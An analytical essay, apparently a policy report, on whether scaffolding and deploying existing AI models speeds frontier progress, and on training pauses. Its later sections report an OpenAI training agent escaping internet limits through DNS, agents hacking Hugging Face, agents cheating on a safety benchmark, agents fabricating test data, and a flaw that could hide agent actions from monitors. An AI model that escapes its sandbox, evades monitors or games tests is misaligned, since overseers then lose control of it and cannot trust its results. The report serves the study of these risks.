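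Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The 26% is also a share of the work rather than a gain in speed. If that share took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI helps with most of the other tasks too, so the true gain could be larger, but the index doesn't measure it.

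OpenAI claims to have built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

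The same data show how much the agents still depend on people. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than the year before. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

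The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress, so the large rise in the index has not produced an equally large rise in that pace.

That finding also comes from Anthropic itself, and METR (2026) criticised the company's reasoning in an earlier assessment of the same risk. METR thought a staff survey in the February risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

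### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models can help find better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this loop separately from the one that runs through revenue. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a laboratory stopped adding researchers and chips. In their model, this happens when

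r × a × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They estimate it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The term c is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. It is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The term a is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The loop sustains itself if a exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, adopting Opus 4.8 would have had to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15%.

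The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

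A loop too weak to sustain itself can still add to progress. Let L be the product r × a × c. If L stays below 1, the model implies that the loop multiplies the long-run effect of any lasting increase in research effort by

1 / (1 − L).

With the fourfold estimate, L is about 0.56 and the multiplier is 2.3. A scaffold that permanently raised research effort by 1% would eventually make algorithms 2.3% more efficient instead of 1%. If the staff were only twice as productive, the multiplier would be about 1.4. The finding that the loop is below the threshold is therefore little reassurance to the people who build such a scaffold.

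The loop also appears to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computation used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. But laboratories don't publish enough data to measure *a* directly, and the loop could weaken if research runs short of computation for experiments. Some improvements also have low ceilings, since a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Some of AlphaEvolve's gains have this limit. Its gains also came from tasks that a computer can score with few resources, and finding out whether a new network design is better takes far more. AI might therefore produce a burst of progress that ends once researchers have used up the easy improvements.

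### Research without a score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no automatic evaluator. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to chips for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

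The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, close to those the authors had chosen, but dismissed them after tests on small datasets, some of which the agents had made up. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also sought reviews from other AI tools, which found many of the faults the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

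Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the original scaffold is probably not the main cause. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Newer models or better scaffolds may do better. The result is good evidence that these agents could not replace a researcher on open-ended questions. It is weaker evidence on whether they speed up research, because a researcher who has a good idea can hand the engineering to an agent and judge the results herself.

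### The same tools in safety research

People can also use research scaffolds to make AI safer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity. It recommends tools like AlphaEvolve for safety problems that researchers can frame as improving one or more numbers.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents running Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to fine-tune a small open-weight model, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores on several safety benchmarks.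 The agents shared their results and built on each other's methods. A separate check disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviours. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. These ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

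Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise their methods after every score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. The comparison still supports the claim that agents can try many more methods than people can. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve their results.

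In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was working to raise the early version's score on that same audit, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours, so the result doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe. If the method works more broadly, it would also help a laboratory prepare its next model for release sooner.

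Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have gotten one included.

A larger difficulty is that many safety problems have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such problems may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Developers could then be confident that a dangerous model was safe. Chen and colleagues worry that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so safety could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

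Which kind of research benefits more also depends on how laboratories divide their computation. For one week in July, Anthropic estimated that safety accounted for 6% of its AI research computation and about 12% of the computation for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. They suggest that slightly more of the automated work goes to safety than in Anthropic's other research, but most of it still serves other purposes.

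### Can a builder keep a general tool out of AI research?

General tools are hard to keep out of AI research because much of that research is ordinary programming. AlphaEvolve can work on any problem for which someone can write an evaluator. A user can switch it from delivery routes to training code by replacing only the starting program and the evaluator. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to other companies and cites the savings in Gemini's training as proof of its value. According to daily.dev, a site for software developers, a logistics company used it to improve its routing by 10.4%, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

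A company that hosts its tool can turn away AI laboratories or forbid certain uses, though it may struggle to tell training code from other numerical software. Someone who publishes the tool can do neither. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source frameworks that followed AlphaEvolve. Another, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. As with other agent frameworks, one more framework of similar quality would therefore add little to what a frontier laboratory already has.

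The invoicing firm's private assistant isn't used for AI research, but a safety researcher who publishes a general scaffold has less control over its use. Chen and colleagues released the code for theirs, and someone could replace its safety benchmarks with programming or mathematics tests and use the scaffold to make models more capable. The safety benchmarks are harder to repurpose. A builder who wants to help safety more than capabilities may therefore do better to work on benchmarks for failures that nobody can yet measure than on a faster general scaffold.

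## Does using untapped ability now slow progress later?

A builder whose scaffold speeds up AI research can concede this and still defend the work. They can argue that if nobody takes the easy gains now, someone will take them later, all at once, when models are stronger and people have less time to react. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, lists a related view among opinions its author had heard. On that view, faster work now may make progress smoother, which could matter more than how long progress takes.

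Suppose better agent design improves AI systems as much as six months of progress in models. If developers adopt it this year, systems jump six months ahead. If they ignore it until a rich company adopts it three years from now, systems make the same jump from a much higher starting point. After that, systems are equally capable in both cases, so adopting the design early only moves the jump to a safer time. But if nobody would otherwise have found the design, using it now makes every later milestone arrive six months sooner.

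### Christiano's estimate

In the 2023 essay where he defended agents that work in readable steps, Paul Christiano also considered how neglecting agents would affect later progress. Companies were investing billions in larger language models. He argued that if they put only millions into agents, a small further investment could greatly improve performance. He called these neglected gains "dry tinder". He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day.

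Let c be the number of days given back later for each day of acceleration now, and let v be the value of a later day compared with a present one. The net value of one day's acceleration, measured in present days, is

cv − 1.

If better agents speed up progress by 30 days and c is 0.5, later progress takes 15 days longer. Powerful AI still arrives 15 days sooner, but more of the remaining time falls in the period when AI is already strong. Christiano guessed that a day in that period is worth about two present days, and in many cases much more. At v = 2, the 15 later days gained are worth as much as the 30 present days lost.

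| Days given back (c) | Net value if v = 1 | Net value if v = 2 | Net value if v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −6 |

Christiano was sympathetic to any value of c from 0 to 0.9, so at v = 2 the result could be anything from a clear loss to a clear gain. A high v weakens the argument if c is negative, because acceleration now then also uses up later time, and the loss is greater when that time is more valuable.

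He thought c is negative for some kinds of progress. Speeding up everything by a day brings later events forward by one day, so c must average zero. It should be above zero in neglected areas, where investment can easily expand later, and below zero in crowded ones. He put software above zero and improvements in chip quantity and quality well below zero. By the same reasoning, c for coding agents should be lower now than in 2023, because Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer neglect them.

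Christiano was ambivalent about the net effect of improving agents. He tentatively guessed it was positive, but he strongly discouraged anyone from doing such work as a way to improve safety. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities, the essay's main subject, were five to ten times the harm from the acceleration it caused.

### Do the gains run out?

Early success can attract money that stays in the field. Christiano accepted that better agents would increase investment in AI, but he expected that investment to run into limits. If laboratories buy all the available chips today, they can train bigger models next year. Further growth then has to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and later for them to build new factories.

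But investment also gets those factories built. Coding agents now bring in much of the revenue that supports AI laboratories' large orders for computation, so revenue from an area with a positive c can fund progress in an area with a negative one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a day's acceleration comes from better agents, with c at 0.5, and half from extra chips, with c at −0.5. The average c is then zero, and people lose the whole day.

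Gains may also compound, as Conjecture warned in its essay against accelerating AI. But under exponential growth, a one-off gain brings every later milestone forward by the same amount. That makes c zero, which supports neither Conjecture nor Christiano. For c to be positive, growth must slow after the early gain. If better agents speed up AI research, growth could speed up instead, and c would be negative.

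In the discussion of Conjecture's essay, a researcher at AI Impacts described preliminary, unpublished work on how advances affect later progress. The researcher compared two simple models:

- An underlying trend sets the pace, and a large advance only puts a technology ahead of it for a while. This corresponds to a c of 1.
- Progress is the sum of advances that arrive at random, and a large one moves everything after it forward. This corresponds to a c of 0.

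In data on AI and other technologies, large advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress, which favours a c near 0. The researcher thought a third model, in which advances come from a limited stock, was closer to the truth, but didn't test it because the data showed no slowdown. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and it mostly covered exponential trends, where it would be hard to see a stock running out. The analysis also used no rigorous statistics. The result is therefore weak evidence, but the debate produced little other evidence on c.

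The history of prompting models to reason step by step shows how hard it is to tell whether people would have found an idea anyway. Conjecture wrote that for a few years only a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the method, and that this drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied in his later essay that people had discovered it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. He thought it spread slowly because few people had access to the model and the method didn't yet work very well. If he is right, keeping such an idea quiet delays progress only briefly, because developers will find it as soon as it becomes useful.

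A participant in the Conjecture discussion argued that using up an overhang would be plainly bad if it were the only step left before AGI. The participant thought it clearly good only if someone is almost certain to use up the overhang eventually and doing so early has no further effect on progress. Christiano drew a different lesson from a similar case, in which existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design. He thought the most important thing would be to notice this, slow down the training of stronger models, and use relatively safe ones for the transformative work. His answer depends on developers slowing down.

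### Is later time worth more?

Christiano thought so for several reasons. He expected much more technical work on AI risk once systems became risky, and thought researchers could then study failures in the laboratory. METR's work on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol supports this second point, since researchers in 2023 had no model that could cheat in such elaborate ways. Governments also seem to respond mainly to what AI can already do.

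Researchers may also find later time harder to use. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, so researchers may have stronger systems to study but less insight into how those systems make decisions. Extra months do little good if companies use them to develop new products. With c at 0.5, a later day has to be worth more than two present days before acceleration is worthwhile, and that value depends on choices that scaffold builders don't control.

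The page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that alignment needs serial effort, with steps that must follow one another, so adding researchers later can't fully make up for years lost at the start. It also argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand much faster AIs to run. In that case, using up today's overhang would not make the later period long enough to be useful.

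### OpenAI's version of the argument

OpenAI used a similar idea in 2023 to defend developing AGI soon. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, and that deploying increasingly powerful systems gives people time to adapt. Sam Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines (AGI comes soon) and a slow takeoff (gradual progress from the first AGI to much more powerful systems). He thought short timelines made a slow takeoff more likely, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

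A compute overhang is a stock of chips that developers could suddenly use for much larger training runs or many more copies of a model. Christiano was writing about unused ability in existing models. OpenAI's version of the argument is about compute overhang, so it defends training stronger models sooner, but someone building an agent wants a defence that doesn't involve a new model.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is a reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning by two outsiders, neither of whom fully believed it. They accepted that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be safer still. But waiting might make a slow takeoff less likely, they argued, because chips could accumulate and more companies could join the race, so it is worth giving up some time now to have more during takeoff. One reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for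 alignment research, which would justify acceleration if each year given up now added more than 0.1 years to takeoff.

Another reader objected that a company can't choose a slow takeoff, only whether to accelerate. The reader imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and acceleration cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. With these survival chances, acceleration would be better even if the second world had only a 3% probability. But the result depends on the assumed 45-point rise in the second world, which critics of the argument dispute.

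If Anyone Builds It calls Altman's argument an excuse and points out that he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. His conduct doesn't refute the argument, but it weakens OpenAI's claim to be acting on it. A company worried about a sudden surge in computing power has little reason to increase the supply of chips, the area where Christiano thought acceleration took away the most time later.

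### The 2025 dispute over whether there is an overhang

The argument also depends on existing models having a lot of unused ability. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that they do. Its author, whom commenters call Gabriel, had studied open-source models at Conjecture. He thinks companies move on to the next model before they understand the current one, so nobody knows how much ability they leave unused. Safety policies that set a limit on capability may then take effect too late.

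Gabriel warned that research on the overhang would directly advance capabilities, since methods that improve old models would probably improve new ones too, and he did not conclude that people should hurry to use the overhang up. He contrasted the race with a world in which companies got everything they could out of their existing models before starting on the next. That world would have a much smaller overhang, but only because companies delayed the next model. Builders who improve agents while laboratories keep training new models don't create that world.

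One commenter guessed that the overhang of untapped ability had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out much of what models can easily do. Spending far more on computation for each answer might match the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but at an impractical price. The commenter thought more untapped ability could remain in messy tasks that lack a clear measure of success, and that a serious effort to draw it out might make models much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

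The participants disagreed most about scaffolds. Gabriel argued that products such as Cursor and Claude Code exist because they add something useful, and that METR's results were a poor guide to how much, since METR doesn't build coding agents for a living. A critic replied that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with little more than a terminal, against 74% with a fuller setup. METR had worked hard to improve its scaffolds and beaten many commercial ones of the time on its own tests. Yet the critic thought this work had achieved little compared with waiting six months for labs to improve post-training. The critic doubted that even the best scaffold available three years later would clearly beat a six-month wait.

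The same critic was more worried about unused ability that further training could release. Reasoning models, which developers train with RL to work through a problem at length before answering, had shown that such ability existed, but it was unclear how much remained. If most of the unused ability can be released only by changing a model's weights, the laboratories can use it up, but a scaffold built by an outside firm will use very little of it.

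Later evidence supports the critic on coding. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for either product over METR's own scaffolds, and its earlier tests with a few other models had suggested the same. But another commenter had pointed out that companies put most of their effort into coding. Anthropic blamed many of Claude's mistakes in running a small shop on missing tools and prompts, and that commenter estimated that such projects received less than a tenth of the work that went into Claude Code's scaffold. The large gains on ARC-AGI-3 and in AISI's cyber tests likewise suggest that the overhang is larger where developers have done less work.

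A sceptic suggested asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match today's with the best possible elicitation. If they can't, the untapped ability is worth less than that many months of progress. Gabriel answered such doubts by saying that people would know far more about using these models in three years, so failing to name the missing improvements today is little evidence that they don't exist. Someone could test his claim by using 2028 methods on a 2025 model.

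### How to estimate c

A large overhang doesn't by itself make c large. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that a limit on training computation leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly and progress can largely catch up to where it would have been. The same condition applies to neglected scaffolds. Developers can build a scaffold quickly, so catching up should be easy, but c is large only if they would actually have built it.

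The most direct evidence would come from two similar kinds of task, one of which got better agents earlier than the other. Researchers could measure how many months the first was ahead just after the improvement, and how far ahead it still was a few years later. Then

c = 1 − (later lead / initial lead).

For a six-month lead, c is 0.5 if the lead shrinks to three months, 0 if it stays at six, and −0.5 if it grows to nine. The comparison would leave out any investment that sped up both kinds of task, so it would tend to overestimate c.

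Existing tests of scaffolds can't replace such a comparison. The gain from OpenHands fell by about 60% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, but this doesn't show that c is 0.6, because the gain is measured in benchmark points, not months. Anthropic may also have trained the newer model to do what such scaffolds did, in which case the early work on scaffolds helped speed up the later model's development.

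Researchers could also look for a slowdown across the whole field after a large reserve is put to use. If reasoning models used up easy gains in post-training, later improvements should have required more computation and research effort than expected from the earlier trend. Laboratories were also spending much more, which could hide a slowdown, so progress at the old pace alone would not show that c is zero.

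## Does the argument hold if frontier training is paused?

Work on existing models can bring a stronger model closer, through product revenue or competition, only if somebody is free to train one. Neither could do so while every leading developer had paused training. The case for deployment work can therefore be made as a policy proposal that developers stop or slow the training of stronger models and put their effort into using the ones they have.

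### An "AI summer"

The best-known proposal of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments would impose a moratorium if companies didn't act quickly. Other AI development would continue. Researchers would make existing systems more accurate, robust and trustworthy, and society would enjoy "a long AI summer" to benefit from these systems and adapt to them. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that the pause would not cover the use of systems already on the market.

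No such pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. He said executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, takes a similar position, favouring rapid adoption of existing models and a pause in scaling up new ones. In the podcast's *Success without Dignity?*, he weighs benefits such as curing diseases against existential risks. Adoption without scaling would ease that trade-off only for benefits that today's models can deliver. Penda's assistant for clinicians needed only GPT-4o, but curing a disease might need a stronger model than the pause would allow.

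The proposal also depends on when the pause begins, because models that exist by then stay in use. In 2023 the strongest was GPT-4, which could not carry out a long cyberattack. In August 2026, OpenAI placed Astra in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity under its own safety framework (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). A pause that began now would leave much more dangerous models in use than the signatories had in mind.

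### What a limit on training would leave open

A binding limit would immediately stop laboratories from spending revenue on larger training runs, but they could still spend it on chips, data centres and research for later. They might even have more money, since chips no longer needed for training could serve customers. If Anthropic had moved a quarter of its computation for training, research and internal use to paying customers in the first half of 2026, it would have had about 60% more computation to serve them.

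Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause lasts two years, and that a laboratory's stock of chips grows fourfold a year if continued deployment brings strong sales and twofold a year otherwise. With strong sales, the laboratory would start its first training run after the pause with 16 times as many chips as before. Without them, it would have four times as many and need two more years to reach 16 times. Continued deployment would therefore bring forward a model trained on that many chips by two years, even though nobody trained a stronger model during the pause. Lifting the pause gradually would prevent a sudden jump to the larger run.

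Existing models could also help researchers find better training algorithms during a pause. Algorithms have recently become roughly three times as efficient each year. If that continued, each chip would be nine times as productive after two years. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers need large training runs to test some ideas. If the pause allowed all other research, researchers could still use scaffolds like AlphaEvolve to prepare for the next model.

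It is also hard to define a stronger model. The letter's wording was "more powerful than GPT-4", while the institute's later answers refer to models "larger than GPT-4" and suggest a threshold for training computation. Computation seemed a reasonable substitute for power in 2023, but by Epoch AI's estimates, a limit set at GPT-4.5's level would have let OpenAI train GPT-5, which was better at many tasks. A limit on pre-training alone would be weaker still, since developers now get large gains from post-training too.

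Existing models would keep their dangerous abilities during a pause. A pause might even reveal more of these abilities, because engineers who could no longer train stronger models would have more reason to work on scaffolds. But testers would have more time to study each model, and software owners would have more time to fix the flaws that models find.

Scaffolds would still carry over to stronger models, but later. After a two-year pause, firms would have two more years' worth of tools and permissions ready for the first new model. If many firms had come to trust the old model to make changes without review, a badly behaved new one could gain wide access within weeks of its release. Firms could also use the pause to improve their safeguards.

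### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it first restricted what its frontier models could do in research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause on running these models wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately.

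OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing. Much of the work with Astra had to wait for more secure environments.

Forlini reports that OpenAI kept working on customer-facing products, and the technology site tbreak notes that the company's service in the United Arab Emirates kept running GPT-5.2. This resembles the arrangement the 2023 signatories wanted, though only at one company and for a very short time.

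The August safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to find information using only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that when the agent's searches failed, it tested its network access and found that it could still reach the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. It used DNS to send questions to a public chatbot, first asking for the capital of France.

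OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. The run did not stop automatically as intended, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. According to OpenAI, the training reward already penalised what the agent had done, so the penalty was not enough to prevent it.

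The company then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, quotes a broader statement by Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, that "all inference" for these models had stopped. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say which models the pause covered, apart from the one in the incident.

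On either description, OpenAI did not treat an existing model with tools as safe just because nobody was training it. That counts against the strong claim, since many scaffolds give a model the same kinds of tools. It is weaker evidence about products. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it later resumed "internal inference", which suggests the stop did not affect customers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also distinguishes research from customers' use of released models, because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

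Safety training doesn't remove the problem, though. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists safeguards for external deployment that cover misaligned behaviour as well as misuse. The invoicing firm can assume that its model has had more safety training than the one that escaped in September, but it still needs to limit what the model can access.

### What has happened since

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, and now trains its frontier models without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages in which agents can practise browsing. OpenAI needs this substitute because it sells agents that browse websites and use apps, so it must train models offline for work that customers will later want them to do online.

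Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new environments, which were still connected to a few services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of these services. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors.

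Independent confirmation of OpenAI's fixes is limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

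OpenAI's two pauses, two weeks in summer and 11 days in autumn, lasted 25 days in total. Its spending on computation has grown about threefold a year, which is about 8% in 25 days. The pauses show that a laboratory can stop some of its training and keep selling its products. They were far too short to show whether people would get much more out of existing models during a long pause, or whether the laboratory would save up chips for the end of it. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

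### When one company pauses alone

Anthropic has also limited some of its training. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy. These measures affected the riskiest work, and the company kept selling its products.

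In June, Anthropic published a blog post that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes as calling for a global pause in AI development. It released a safer version of Mythos the same month. Calling for a pause while releasing a model is consistent if existing models can be safe enough to sell, but the sales also help pay for Anthropic's next model unless a pause stops its development.

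On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside laboratories, the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and governments cooperate globally. Outside evaluation was the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Exame notes that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a joint slowdown. None of the three steps requires a company to stop selling its existing models, so the plan is compatible with an AI summer. But pacing is weaker than a pause, because developers who slow down but keep training can still use product revenue to pay for a stronger model before any limit stops it.

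Critics of the recent pauses doubted that companies would restrain themselves without outside pressure. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. Sydney von Arx, who founded the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked after the September incident whether OpenAI would find the root cause or just patch the problem and resume as soon as possible. Their doubts apply more strongly to a company that sells products during a pause, because it can see how much it might earn from a stronger model.

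President Trump opposes a slowdown for a different reason. Condon quotes him saying that its supporters "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". The institute answered a similar objection in 2023 by saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That answer does not apply to a pause of several years unless other countries join it.

A company that pauses alone can delay the frontier only until a competitor catches up. If the leader is two months ahead and pauses for six months, a competitor that keeps its pace will catch up after two months and lead for the remaining four. The pause then delays the frontier by only two months. Customers may also move to the competitor's newer model, so their spending would fund the competitor's training instead of the leader's. OpenRouter's figures suggest that at least some businesses switch quickly.

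Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a related concern that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them. According to InfoCom, he doubts that the safety benefits justify this burden for a company acting alone. The institute argued in 2023 that a public commitment by all laboratories would relieve the pressure to keep training larger models. OpenAI's Pachocki likewise said in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing across laboratories and countries.

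### What a pause would have to cover

A pause can reduce the danger that a product adds by speeding up stronger models, but it can't directly reduce the danger from the model inside the product. Let m be the risk from misuse or bad behaviour of the existing model, a the risk from acceleration, and b the share of that acceleration that the pause prevents. The total risk is then

m + a(1 − b).

The invented project described earlier has 10 units of benefit and 1 of risk. If m is 0.4 and a is 0.6, a pause that prevented all the acceleration would reduce the risk to 0.4, and one that prevented half would reduce it to 0.7. If the extra attention to existing models also doubled m, a pause that prevented half the acceleration would leave the risk at 1.1, slightly higher than without a pause.

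For continued deployment to meet the strong claim, and add no catastrophic danger at all, a pause would have to cover:

- every developer able to train beyond the limit, in every country, with inspections to check that they comply;
- all training that makes the strongest models generally more capable, including reinforcement learning and training on records from better scaffolds;
- the build-up of chips and algorithms for a larger run later, unless developers can restart training only after showing that the next model is safe;
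- dangerous uses of existing models, with regular tests in the best available scaffolds and the power to restrict or withdraw a model that fails.

A rule about existing models goes well beyond a pause in training, and no rule can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A pause could therefore make the strong claim nearly true for a narrow tool like Penda's, but not for general agents that can run code and use the internet.

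The weak claim needs much less, because deployment only has to add less danger per unit of benefit than training a stronger model would. A government deciding whether to limit training is choosing between these two options. The limit would have to bind all the leading developers and count post-training as well as pre-training. Developers would also have to keep testing the models they sell and remain able to restrict them. Some chips and better algorithms could still accumulate, as long as the limit did not end all at once. In the invented example, a pause that prevented half the acceleration would leave the project with 0.07 units of risk per unit of benefit, compared with 0.4 for the new frontier model. Doubling m would raise the project's figure to only 0.11.
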